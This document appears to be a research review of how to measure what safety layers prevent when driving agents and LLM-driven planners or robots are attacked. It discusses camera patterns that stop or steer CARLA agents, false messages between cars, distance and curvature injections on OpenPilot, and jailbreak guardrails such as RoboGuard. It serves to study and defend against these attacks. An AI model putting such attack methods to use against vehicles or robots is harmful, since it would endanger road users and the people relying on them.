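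*SafeCoop* (2025) has the same gap. In 32 CARLA scenarios, it tests cars that send each other messages in ordinary language, with a filter that discards suspicious messages. Like the text cleaner tested on Alpamayo, the filter isn't a safety layer, but the four-arm design also applies to it. False message content lowered the average driving score from 55.9 to 30.3, and the filter raised it to 51.3.

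The filter appears to recover 82% of the loss. But a filter can also discard genuine messages, and cars that exchanged no messages scored only 34.7 without an attack. A clean run with the filter on would show whether it discards enough genuine messages to make ordinary driving worse.

A study that leaves out both arms with the layer off can't show what the layer prevented. In *DURA-CPS* (2025), a safety monitor checks the manoeuvres of a language-model planner in CARLA, and an emergency brake can act on its warnings. Under an attack that adds a ghost obstacle, the monitor flagged danger in 13 of 15 runs, and one run ended in a collision. *DURA-CPS* attributes much of the difference between warnings and collisions to the emergency brake. The brake may have made that difference, but some of the 13 runs might never have led to a crash, because the car can't hit a ghost obstacle. Attacked runs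 with the monitor and brake off would show how often the attack leads to a collision without them.

Some studies include no runs with a safety layer. Gaber and colleagues used a traffic simulator with a built-in check that limits a car to a safe following speed, but they disabled the check for cars acting on messages. Their results therefore show what false messages can do when nothing overrules the resulting command. Running the same cases with the check on would measure residual harm.

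Some robot safety studies include all four kinds of run. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tests RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a robot's plans against safety rules. The robot completed all of its safe tasks with and without the guardrail. One kind of attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without it and 2.3% with it. The study measured completed tasks in the clean runs but harmful behaviour in the attacked runs. This difference matters little for a robot looking for objects in an office, which would rarely do harm by accident. A driving study needs to count collisions in all four kinds of run, because clean runs can also end in crashes.

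The same study shows why one attacked arm with the layer on may not be enough. When the attacker could search for weaknesses in the guarded robot and see the guardrail's internal state, the attack's success rate rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. Running the same attack with the layer off and on isolates the layer's effect. A fifth arm, with an attack adapted to the layer, would measure the harm from an attacker who has planned for it.

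### Which harms to count separately

Residual harm should be reported separately for each kind of harm, because a safety layer can reduce one kind and increase another. The driving score hides these trade-offs, and so does the infraction penalty, which *AD²* also reports for its attacked CARLA runs.

**Collisions by object struck.** An overall score can improve substantially while one type of collision barely declines. In *SafeCoop*, the attack that lowered the driving score to 30.3 also raised the rate of collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 0.15 to 0.41. The filter recovered most of the lost driving score but reduced this collision rate only to 0.39, removing about 8% of the increase. Most of the improvement in the score probably came from route completion, which rose from 42.6% to 62.5%.

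**Impact speed.** In the earlier example of a car 18 metres behind another, emergency braking based on a false distance reduced the closing speed at impact from 8.9 to about 7 metres per second. A collision count would show no benefit, although the impact energy, which rises with the square of the speed, would be about 38% lower. The average speed of the remaining collisions can make a helpful layer look harmful, because the average rises if the layer prevents only the slow collisions. A better measure is the share of all runs that have an impact above a stated speed.

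A study should report all collisions, with at-fault collisions as a separate figure. Counting only collisions that are the car's fault is useful for comparing agents, but it can hide the effect of an attack. Suppose a pattern makes the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear, and another vehicle hits it from behind. Many fault rules would blame the other driver, even though the attack caused the crash. The four-arm design already accounts for collisions unrelated to the attack by subtracting the clean rate, so there is no need to filter them out by fault.

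The learned backup tested by Chen and colleagues reduced forward collisions from 99 to 2 in 120 attacked runs, but runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 21 to 79. Counting only forward collisions would have made the backup appear to remove nearly all the harm. Red-light and stop-sign violations also need separate counts, because a layer that watches the vehicle ahead does not stop the car from running them.

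Gaber and colleagues recorded 66 collisions in their clean case and 66 in the case that combined all their attacks. Near misses, defined as encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, rose from 794 to 859, a difference that the collision totals don't show. Each case was run only once, so chance could explain some of this increase.

The threshold for a near miss has to be strict enough to distinguish danger from ordinary traffic. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that successful open-loop attacks on Alpamayo 1's path raised the rate of near encounters from about 61% to 66%. Most of the clean paths already counted as near encounters, so this measure is weak evidence of how dangerous the attacked paths were.

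Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by recording the safety margin. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) records the smallest distance to an obstacle ahead and the largest distance from the lane centre in each run. It compares runs with injected faults to 50 clean runs (golden runs) per scenario. For one driving system, the median clean run kept at least 16 metres from the nearest obstacle ahead and stayed within 2 centimetres of the lane centre. Such a comparison can show that an attack reduces the safety margin even when no run ends in a crash.

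**Incomplete routes.** The rule for ending a run can determine how many routes are left unfinished. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses CARLA to test safety layers that brake when the learned part of the agent misses an obstacle. The simulation ends as soon as emergency braking brings the car to a full stop, so every successful emergency stop leaves the route unfinished, and the run can't show whether the car would have moved off again.

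A better rule would give the car a fixed time to resume its journey, then record where it had stopped and whether it was blocking traffic. In the invented example, many of the 92 failed routes might involve only a short delay, while others might leave the car stranded on a level crossing.

### Rates per run, per kilometre and per encounter

The choice of denominator can change which attack looks worse. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) tested an agent in 120 clean runs and 120 runs under each of four attacks on its camera images. They used the same routes and random seed each time and ended a run at the first collision. The table shows their results for clean driving and three of the attacks, with rates calculated from their counts.

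| Attack | Collisions | Red lights ignored | Traffic lights met | Ignored per run | Ignored per light met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 28 | 417 | 0.23 | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | 56 | 162 | 339 | 1.35 | 48% |
| NewtonFool | 99 | 156 | 227 | 1.30 | 69% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

HopSkipJump and NewtonFool caused about the same number of red-light violations per run, but NewtonFool caused clearly more per traffic light encountered, because its cars crashed earlier and met fewer lights. The Basic Iterative Method caused no violations because every car crashed before it reached a light. Judged only by violations per run, this attack would seem to make the car break fewer traffic laws than it did in clean driving.

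A similar problem arises when the collision rate covers only runs that reach a certain stage. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) defines the collision rate as the share of successfully planned trajectories that end in a collision. Suppose the planner finds a path in 90 of 100 clean scenarios, and 9 of these paths lead to a collision. Under attack, it finds a path in only 50 scenarios, and 5 lead to a collision. The collision rate is 10% in both cases, although the number of scenarios with a safe path falls from 81 to 45. The study also reports a safe driving rate over all scenarios, which would show this drop.

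Collision rates per kilometre suit attacks that last for the whole drive, such as corrupted text at every call to the model, though early crashes can distort them. They work badly for a single billboard. If a one-kilometre route passes one billboard and 14 of 200 attacked cars crash there, the rate is about 0.07 per kilometre, or slightly more if the crashed cars stop early. On ten-kilometre routes with the same billboard, the rate would be about a tenth as high, although the billboard would be just as dangerous.

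A rate per encounter avoids this dilution. An encounter should mean the car came close enough for the attack to affect its sensors, whether or not the model was fooled. In the clean arms, the matching encounter is a drive past the same place without the attack. If only half the cars in the invented example passed the billboard, and all the residual harm came from them, 6 points per run would become 12 points per encounter.

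Where the encounter happens also matters. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* triggers its faults near decision points and restricted zones, where a wrong command does the most damage. This is a sensible way to test a safety layer, but a rate measured there would overstate the danger on ordinary roads.

Rates per encounter also leave out any runs in which a cautious layer stops the car before it reaches the billboard. The main result should therefore be the rate over all runs, reported with the route length and the number of encounters.

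### Finding where the attack stopped

The four arms show how much harm a layer prevents, but not how it prevents it. To learn how, a researcher can count the runs that reach each event between the attack and the harm. The table continues the invented example with these counts for the 200 attacked runs with the layer off and the 200 with it on. It includes only the events that lead to a collision.

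| Event | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| The attack misleads the model | 180 | 180 |
| The agent outputs a dangerous command | 150 | 150 |
| A dangerous command reaches the wheels | 150 | 25 |
| The car is on course for a collision | 112 | 18 |
| Collision | 90 | 14 |

The columns differ mainly when the command passes through the safety layer, where the number of runs falls from 150 to 25. The model is still just as easy to mislead. If the number had fallen to 25 before the command reached the layer, the agent's own rules or controller would have caused the drop. In a real test, the upper rows might also differ, because a car slowed by the layer encounters the attack from different positions. Some of these events also happen without an attack, so the count from clean runs should be subtracted from each row.

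Fault-injection research has used this kind of reporting for years. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), 3,656 of 3,678 activated faults produced an observable error, but only 1,316 led to a hazard such as leaving the lane or following too closely. Some errors did no harm because the cruise control relied mainly on radar to track the vehicle ahead. The study tested faults rather than attacks, and an attacker would try to choose errors that lead to a hazard.

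The counts can also show that a layer detected the danger but failed to change the command. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which animals cross the road. The RSS monitor called for braking, but the agent chose a different plan because that plan scored higher, and the car hit the animals. The log shows that RSS needed more authority over the final command rather than better detection, whereas a collision count would suggest that it had missed the animals.

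Gaber and colleagues traced how individual messages affected the car's movement. In one case, a stationary car falsely reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind it set a target speed of 18 metres per second, accelerated, and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second.

Tracing and subtraction can give different totals. False reports of speed and motion raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105, but only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time. Knock-on effects or chance may account for the rest of the increase. When Gaber and colleagues combined all the attacks, the total stayed at 66, yet 7 of those collisions involved a car that was acting on a false message. They acknowledge that some of the 7 might have happened anyway. Reporting both totals lets readers see how much of the increase a study can trace to the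 attack.

Counts for each event also provide a check on the results. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guardrails on a simulated household robot and measured how often each one intervened and how often the harm occurred. RoboGuard intervened in about 18% of the attacked episodes on average. The share of episodes that ended in harm fell by about 24 points, from 47.7% without a guardrail to 23.9% with RoboGuard.

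A guardrail that acts in 18% of episodes and changes nothing in the others can't prevent harm in 24%. RoboGuard may have altered some plans in ways the count missed, or the guarded and unguarded episodes may have differed for another reason. In a driving study, a gap like this would be a reason to check that the arms had the same routes, traffic and seeds.

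## Attacks on CARLA agents that contain override rules

Some CARLA agents contain override rules, which replace the learned model's steering when it differs too much from the planned route. Such a rule can cancel attacks and can also make the model look more robust than it is, particularly when the rule is part of the test software rather than the agent.

### Stopping and steering three agents

Wong and colleagues attacked three agents with the code and settings their developers had submitted to the CARLA Leaderboard. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints and have a route-following rule. Rails outputs steering, throttle and brake directly and receives no GPS targets, so it can't have such a rule. They tested the agents on a straight road and at a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's city maps. When not under attack, all three agents drove through both places without an infraction.

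The stopping attack used a pattern on the surface of the straight road. It stopped all three cars, and the Leaderboard recorded unfinished routes. With TCP, the researchers also tried a pattern of random noise and a pattern that they had not adjusted for the simulator's lighting. The car drove past both, so it wasn't stopping for just any strange object on the road. Three repeats of the TCP test gave the same result. The route rules in TCP and NEAT didn't prevent the stops because they don't control speed.

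The steering attacks targeted TCP and NEAT. The patterns were meant to send the car left into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it continue straight at the turn. In every frame, the researchers recorded the aim angle (the direction of the model's waypoints) and the steering command that reached the car, so they could see where an attack failed. The patterns changed the aim angle, but the cars stayed in their lanes.

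| Test | Agent | Route rule on | Route rule off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping pattern | TCP, NEAT | Car stops | Not reported |
| Stopping pattern | Rails | Car stops | No such rule |
| Steering pattern | TCP | Car stays in lane | Lane infraction |
| Steering pattern | NEAT | Car stays in lane | Car still follows the turn |
| Aim angle forced to a constant value | TCP, NEAT | Car stays in lane | Lane infraction |

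The test in the last row, which forced the aim angle, is the strongest evidence that the rules work. The researchers bypassed the model and set the angle to a constant left turn, which gives an attacker more control than a printed pattern could. The cars still stayed in their lanes, so a better pattern with the same goal would probably have failed too. The test doesn't cover an attacker who keeps the deviation small enough to avoid triggering the rule.

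NEAT resisted the steering pattern even without its route rule. Wong and colleagues think its PID controller was probably responsible. However, the same controller carried out the forced turn, so it doesn't block every wrong turn. The pattern only weakened the right turn that the model predicted, and the controller may have smoothed out a change this small.

Wong and colleagues describe clean and attacked runs with the route rule on, but only an attacked run with it off, so one arm of the four-arm design is missing. Turning the rule off may therefore have contributed to TCP's lane infraction along with the attack. The attack is the more likely cause because the aim angle turned left under attack, but some agents drive very badly without this kind of rule even when nobody is attacking them.

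### Where steering attacks may be impossible

Wong and colleagues also claim that TCP's GPS-based rules alone make steering attacks impossible at 30% or more of the locations in Town 2. They base this on an analysis of the routes in the Leaderboard's driving scenarios, not on attacks at each location. They don't show the calculation, but they presumably reason that any aim angle large enough to take the car out of its lane at these locations would also trigger the rules.

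The figure is a lower bound on the share of locations where an attack can't work, so attacks wouldn't necessarily succeed at the other 70%. Both steering patterns failed against TCP, at two different kinds of location. The figure also covers only steering attacks. The stopping pattern worked against TCP on the same straight road where the rule defeated the steering pattern, so a location that is safe from a steering attack can still be vulnerable to a stopping attack.

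The percentage also depends on TCP's settings and on the map, and could be very different in a town with more bends or for an agent with a more tolerant rule.

### A steering rule in the test software

TCP's route rule is part of the agent, so it would be present in any benchmark that runs TCP. Bench2Drive has a similar rule in the default controller of its test harness, the software that runs an agent through a benchmark. *Comfortably Stuck*, which also found the errors in Bench2Drive's comfort score, shows how much this rule can affect the results.

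The controller calculates one steering angle toward a point about 4 metres ahead on the model's waypoints, and another toward the next target point on the route. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the tracking error is large. This is meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns. In some scenarios, though, the controller replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames.

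*Comfortably Stuck* measured the effect on ten Bench2Drive routes with two driving models, UniAD and VAD. It also tested a baseline that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers only toward the route target.

| Model | Driving score, replacement on | Driving score, replacement off | Success rate, on | Success rate, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 30% | 0% |
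| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 30% | 30% |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | 20% | – |

These runs had no attacker. Without the replacement, UniAD's score fell by 34 points, or nearly two-thirds, while VAD's hardly changed. Ten routes are too few to rule out a small effect on VAD, but UniAD's loss is much larger than the usual variation between runs. UniAD had apparently relied on the controller for much of its steering.

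The baseline doesn't use a camera, so it would get a perfect result in a test of camera attacks, and it scored less than 5 points below UniAD. An attack that ruined UniAD's steering might therefore barely lower its score under the default controller, as long as the car kept moving at a sensible speed. A researcher could easily conclude that UniAD resists steering attacks when the harness was doing the steering.

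The rule also hides some attacks more than others. On a straight road with the route target directly ahead, the route angle is zero. If an attack turns the waypoints 15 degrees to the left, the controller picks the smaller angle and the car drives straight on. At a junction where the route target is 40 degrees to the right, an attack might make the model carry straight on. The model's angle is then the smaller one, so the controller uses it unless the tracking error is large enough to trigger the other condition. A test with this controller could make missed turns look more dangerous than swerves, even if the model were equally vulnerable to both.

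*Comfortably Stuck* warns that the replacement may also suppress a sharp turn around an obstacle, because the angle toward the route target is shallower. A car that crashes under attack may therefore have crashed because the harness overrode a correct swerve.

### Why an ablation should disclose the rule

An ablation of a safety layer turns the layer off to find out what it contributes. The runs with the layer off are supposed to show what the attack does to an unprotected car, but the car still has some protection if the harness replaces the steering in those runs.

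Suppose an attack would push the car out of its lane in 60 of 100 drives, but the harness's override rule prevents 45 of these departures. With the safety layer off, the researcher sees the remaining 15. If the layer reduces them to 5, the researcher reports that it prevented 10. On a car without the override rule, all 60 departures would happen unless the layer prevented them, and the results don't show how many it would prevent.

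A report should therefore state whether the replacement was active and in what share of frames it changed the steering, separately for clean and attacked runs. If the share rises under attack, the harness is probably cancelling some of the attack's effect. The best solution is to repeat all four arms with the replacement off, although this works better for VAD than for UniAD. Without the replacement, VAD's success rate can still fall under attack, but UniAD's is already zero on the ten routes.

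Other harness settings can also change scores. In the training data, the navigation point was usually about 5 metres ahead, but Bench2Drive's planner placed it roughly ten times farther away. When *Comfortably Stuck* brought the evaluation closer to the training data, with the steering replacement already off, UniAD's score rose to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. If an attack study changed this setting between its clean and attacked runs, the difference could look like an effect of the attack.

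### Camera attacks that caused crashes

*AD²* reports much worse results for the agents. Attacks on the cameras of TransFuser and InterFuser reduced their driving scores by up to 99%. Both agents also use lidar, which the attacks did not alter. One attack blurred the images, as sound waves can when they disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another added faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects, and the third added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The attacks altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second).

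Each agent drove one 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, once without an attack and 18 times with different attack settings. *AD²* gives only the total number of collisions in each run, but the infraction penalty shows what the car hit, because each kind of object has its own factor. For example, three collisions and a penalty of 0.18 must mean one pedestrian and two vehicles (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). The table's breakdown by object comes from this calculation.

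| | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score, clean run | 100 | 74.2 |
| Average driving score, 18 attacked runs | 34.7 | 56.7 |
| Attacked runs with a collision | 14 | 10 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 42 | 7 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 8 | 2 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 1 | 4 |
| Red lights ignored | 4 | 12 |
| Attacked runs that didn't finish the route | 4 | 2 |

Most of the lost points came from crashes rather than stalled cars. TransFuser hit something in 14 of its 18 attacked runs and still reached the destination in 12 of those 14. InterFuser still reached the destination in 8 of its 10 runs with a collision.

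TransFuser's two lowest scores, both a loss of more than 99%, came from very different drives. It scored 0.13 with every frame blurred. The car hit five vehicles and six fixed objects and ran three red lights before it got stuck 65% of the way along the route. It scored 0.26 with strong interference in every frame. The car hit nothing and broke no traffic rule, but it stopped after about 3 metres and didn't move again.

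The reason for this stall is unclear. *AD²* suggests that the car left its lane and met an obstacle, but its own log for the run records no collision and no driving outside the lane.

A route-following rule would probably not have prevented most of TransFuser's crashes. In 13 of the 14 runs with a collision, the car's average distance from the lane centre was between 0.13 and 0.38 metres, compared with 0.23 metres in the clean run. The car was mostly in its lane but failed to stop for traffic. This also helps explain why *AD²* found much more harm than the steering tests on TCP and NEAT. The attacks in *AD²* lasted the whole route and could affect braking as well as steering, whereas Wong and colleagues placed their patterns at one location and tried to push the car out of its lane.

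The results for single settings are much less reliable than the overall pattern. Under strong interference, TransFuser stalled when the attack affected every frame, scored 100 when it affected every fourth frame, and hit three vehicles when it affected every eleventh. It's hard to see why more frequent interference would make the car safer. *AD²* suggests that the effect depends on whether the strips cover something important at a critical moment, and acknowledges that the simulation has some randomness. One run per setting is not enough to separate these two effects.

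### What InterFuser's safety controller reads

*AD²* attributes InterFuser's smaller loss to its safety controller. *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022), which introduced InterFuser, explains that this controller gets its inputs from the agent's own neural network. The network outputs waypoints, a map of nearby objects, and a prediction about traffic lights and stop signs. Each cell of the map holds the probability that an object is there, along with the object's position, size and heading. The controller estimates where the objects will move and chooses a safe speed. It makes an emergency stop if the predicted light isn't green or the network detects a stop sign ahead.

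An attack on the cameras can therefore corrupt both the waypoints and the controller's input. It may affect the map less than the traffic-light prediction, because lidar can still detect a vehicle in front of the car but can't tell whether a light is red. InterFuser's infractions are roughly consistent with this, since it ran a red light in 12 of its 18 attacked runs and hit far fewer vehicles than TransFuser. But it also hit four pedestrians, compared with TransFuser's one, even though intact lidar might be expected to prevent such collisions. These numbers are small and come from a single route.

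*AD²* has no runs with the safety controller off, so it can't show how much the controller helped. The two agents also have different networks, so the gap between them could come from the networks or the controller. The harm the attacks caused to InterFuser is also uncertain, because its run without an attack timed out after 74% of the route. *AD²* attributes the timeout to slow driving and unnecessary stops.

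InterFuser finished the route in 16 of the 18 attacked runs, and in three of those it scored 100, more than it had without an attack. Ten of its 12 red-light violations happened in runs that covered the whole route. Some may have been in the last quarter, which the clean run never reached, so InterFuser might have run those lights even without an attack. A fair comparison would need several clean runs that reach the end, or a count limited to the part of the route that both the clean and attacked runs covered.

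*AD²* also presents a detector that correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of the three attacks. But the detector doesn't control the car, and *AD²* leaves switching to a safe backup controller for future work, so the detector's effect on collisions is unknown.

### Formal shields and language-driven agents

A limited search of research papers found no CARLA study that puts RSS or another formal shield around a driving agent and then attacks the agent. One may well exist, but the closest studies found have important gaps. *DURA-CPS* attacked a language-model planner that had a safety monitor and an emergency brake, but included no runs with both switched off. Hamid and colleagues altered the instructions of language-driven agents that had no safety layer.

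*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit logical rules to check the decisions of language-driven models. Its program detects road users in the front camera image and turns them into statements such as "a cyclist is approaching ahead". A rule then requires the car to slow down or stop. The program also uses the previous four time steps, so it can respond to a danger that has been building up.

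If the model's decision breaks a rule, GuardAD adds a warning to the prompt, queries the model again and accepts the new answer. A shield in the strict sense would substitute a safe command itself, so GuardAD gives a weaker guarantee. GuardAD also relies on the camera image, which an attack may have altered.

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks on recorded accident videos, with a model called DriveLM. The accident rate is the share of cases in which GPT-4o judged that the model's answer would lead to an accident. The study has all four arms, so residual harm can be calculated:

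| Attack | Accident rate without GuardAD | Accident rate with GuardAD | Increase due to attack, without | Increase due to attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.13% | 35.61% | – | – |
| CoA | 83.13% | 50.61% | 19 points | 15 points |
| ADvLM | 81.13% | 50.61% | 17 points | 15 points |
| CAD | 82.13% | 52.61% | 18 points | 17 points |

GuardAD lowers the accident rate by about 30 points under attack and by almost as much without an attack. With GuardAD on, the attacks still add 15 to 17 points to the accident rate, so it removes only 6–21% of the increase they cause. GuardAD makes the model's decisions safer in general without making the model much harder to attack.

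Even this result needs caution. Zhang and colleagues give figures for DriveLM alone and with four different safeguards, and the attack raises the accident rate by an exact whole number of points in all 15 combinations. Real measurements reported to two decimal places would almost never show this pattern. The researchers may have rounded the increases and then added them to the clean rates, but they don't explain the pattern.

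They also tried a version closer to a shield, which forces the car to slow down or stop whenever the model breaks a rule. Without an attack, it reduced the accident rate to 28.74%, but the model's score for answer quality fell to 38.16, compared with 52.21 for the standard version and 42.42 for the model alone. They didn't test this version under attack, and their CARLA test had no attacker either. The model failed on most CARLA routes even with GuardAD, which raised the share of successful routes from 8.46% to 12.32%.

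*SafeCoop* attacked language-driven cars in CARLA, with a message filter as the defence. Its results suggest that a shield would be most useful when messages are blocked. False messages lowered the driving score the most, but the rate of collisions with vehicles hardly changed (0.51 without an attack and 0.55 with it). Blocking messages lowered the score less but nearly tripled that collision rate, to 1.49. The filter can't help against this attack because it has no messages to check. A shield that used each car's own sensors would still work, and running RSS in the same 32 scenarios would show how many of these collisions it prevents.

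## Emergency braking, command limits and driver takeover under attack

Chen and colleagues ran three attacks on OpenPilot, first with no added safety layer and then with seven layers or combinations of layers. This allows a comparison of emergency braking, command limits and a human driver under the same attacks.

### The OpenPilot experiment

The team used the MetaDrive simulator and six highway scenarios that the US road safety agency lists as high-risk. In each one, OpenPilot drives at 50 mph and catches up with a slower vehicle. In four scenarios, that vehicle holds its speed, speeds up, slows down or brakes to a stop. In the other two, another car cuts in, or the nearer of two vehicles ahead changes lane. The OpenPilot car started 60 or 230 metres behind, and the team ran each scenario ten times from each distance, which gives 120 runs for each attack and set of safety layers.

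The false-distance attack adds 10 to 38 metres to the model's estimate of the gap ahead. The false-curvature attack makes a 3% change to the model's output for how sharply to turn when the car crosses an area of road that stands in for a printed pattern. The mixed attack does both.

All three attacks alter the model's output directly, so the results measure how well the safety layers work once the model has been fooled. A real pattern that often failed to fool the model would cause fewer accidents.

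The simulated driver brakes hard after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a gap shorter than one vehicle length, or another car cutting in. If the car gets within half a metre of a lane line, or a lane departure warning sounds, the driver steers back to the centre. Both responses start 2.5 seconds after the trigger.

### Accidents prevented

Without a safety layer, every attacked run ended in either a forward collision or a lane accident, in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. The table shows the share of these accidents that each set of layers prevented.

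| Safety layers | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| AEB on corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, limits, AEB on corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, limits, AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
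| Learned backup | 32.50% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

When the attack falsified distance, the AEB prevented either every accident or about one in five, depending on where it got its data. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, although the true accident rate could still be above zero in the setup that had no accidents in 120 runs.

AEB can't steer, yet it prevented about 40% of the lane accidents caused by false curvature. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was also accelerating toward the vehicle ahead, so AEB stopped the car before it left the lane. All six scenarios had a vehicle ahead. On an empty road, AEB would have nothing to brake for and wouldn't prevent these accidents.

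The false-curvature attack also provides a rough check on random variation. It does not change the distance estimate, so the "corrupted" AEB data should be correct in these runs and the two kinds of AEB should perform about equally well. They did when used alone (40.00% and 40.83%), but they differed by 6 points when combined with the driver and command limits. A difference of that size elsewhere in the table may therefore be random variation.

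The published table has some smaller problems. For the driver alone under false distance, it lists 51.17% forward collisions, 0.83% lane accidents and 40.00% prevented, which add up to only 92%. The first figure is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which is 71 of 120 runs and would bring the total to 100%. No whole number of runs out of 120 gives 51.17%. The 47.27% in the false-curvature column fits 52 of 110 runs, which suggests ten runs are missing.

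Slippery roads weakened the protection against steering errors most. With the driver, command limits and an AEB system that used corrupted data, halving the road's friction made little difference. Cutting it by three-quarters, to represent ice, reduced the prevention rate from 47.27% to 18.33% for false curvature, but only from 50.83% to 43.33% for false distance.

The learned backup is a small neural network that predicts throttle and steering from the last 0.2 seconds of driving. Under the false-distance attack, it replaced many forward collisions with lane accidents, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its poor lane-keeping. The attack did not alter OpenPilot's steering, so a backup that took over only throttle and brakes might have prevented forward collisions without causing so many lane accidents.

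### How quickly the driver reacts

Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds.

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
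| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

A fast reaction helped most against false curvature, because a car can leave its lane within a second or two. It helped much less against false distance, where even a driver who reacted in one second failed to prevent nearly half of the accidents.

The driver's triggers may be part of the reason. One is a gap shorter than a vehicle length, about 4.5 metres. When the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second, as it does behind a car going 30 mph, the cars touch half a second later. An attentive real driver would probably brake well before that.

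### The mixed attack

Under the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but the driver and AEB together prevented only 50–52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the AEB overriding the driver, but their comparison changes two things at once, because every run with both the driver and AEB also had command limits. Converting the published percentages into numbers of runs shows where the drop begins:

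| Safety layers | Forward collisions | Lane accidents | No accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 115 | 0 |
| Driver | 10 | 27 | 83 |
| Driver and command limits | 9 | 65 | 46 |
| Driver, limits, AEB on corrupted data | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Driver, limits, AEB with its own sensor | 0 | 58 | 62 |

The number of runs without an accident falls from 83 to 46 when the command limits are added, then rises to 60 or 62 when AEB is added as well. The AEB's priority may still have caused some accidents, but it can't explain the drop, which occurs without AEB.

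It is also unclear whether the command limits are the cause. They could do harm if they weakened the driver's own braking or steering, but Chen and colleagues give the driver priority over them. The limits also made little difference under the single attacks, raising prevention by 5 points for false distance and lowering it by 2.5 points for false curvature. The driver didn't miss the drift more often with the limits, steering in 32.5% of mixed-attack runs both with and without them.

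The driver-only result may be the one that needs explaining, because a mixed attack should usually be at least as hard to stop as either of its parts. For the other six sets of layers, prevention under the mixed attack was at most 7 points above the lower of the two single-attack figures, but for the driver alone it was 21 points above the higher one.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the driver also prevented 68–71% of mixed-attack accidents with reaction times of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. Perhaps braking in response to the false distance slowed the car and left more time to correct the steering, but that should also have helped when the command limits were on. It doesn't explain, either, why the driver hit the vehicle ahead in only 10 runs under the mixed attack, when the same distance error alone led to about 71 forward collisions.

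The published data therefore can't show whether the layers interfered with each other, the driver-only runs had a different setup, or the table contains an error. Two more sets of runs would help, one with only command limits and one with the driver and AEB but no limits. The code is public, so other researchers could run both.

### The missing clean runs

Chen and colleagues appear to report no clean runs with the safety layers on, the arm needed to calculate residual harm.

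Of the 12 accidents in clean runs without added layers, 10 happened in the 20 runs where the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop. Ten of those 20 runs began at each of the two starting distances, so every run from one distance may have crashed and none from the other. If so, the ten repeats at each distance were nearly identical, and the 120 runs provide much less evidence than 120 independent runs would.

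The missing arm matters little for AEB with its own sensor under the false-distance attack, because no attacked run ended in an accident and the residual accident rate therefore can't be above zero. It matters more for the layers that only partly worked. Without a layer, the attack raised the accident rate from 10% to 100%, an increase of 90 percentage points. With AEB on corrupted data, the rate under attack was 80.83%. That AEB removed between 10% of the attack-caused accidents (1 − 80.83/90), if it prevented every accident in clean driving, and 21% (1 − 70.83/90), if it prevented none of them. The same calculation for the driver alone under the mixed attack gives 66–77%. These ranges assume that the layers don't cause extra accidents in clean driving.

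That assumption needs testing. Without an attack, OpenPilot came within half a metre of a lane line in four of the six scenarios, close enough to make the simulated driver steer. Attack-free runs with the driver active would show whether these corrections are harmless.

In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) tested a vision-language-action model with and without a rule-based AEB on the same 150 scenes in AlpaSim, with no attacker. The AEB has its own object detector but uses the same front camera as the model. Each figure in the table is the average number of scenes affected over two runs of the full set.

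| Result | AEB off | AEB on |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 34 | 11 |
| Hit from behind | 15 | 24 |
| Left the road | 22.5 | 29 |
| Left the permitted corridor around the route | 10 | 12 |

The AEB prevented about two-thirds of the at-fault collisions, but more cars were hit from behind. In the first set of runs, it also led to new at-fault collisions in three scenes where the model alone had received full marks. More cars also left the road, perhaps partly because a car that avoids a collision drives for longer and has more time to make a steering error. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the AEB's thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so it may do worse in other scenes.

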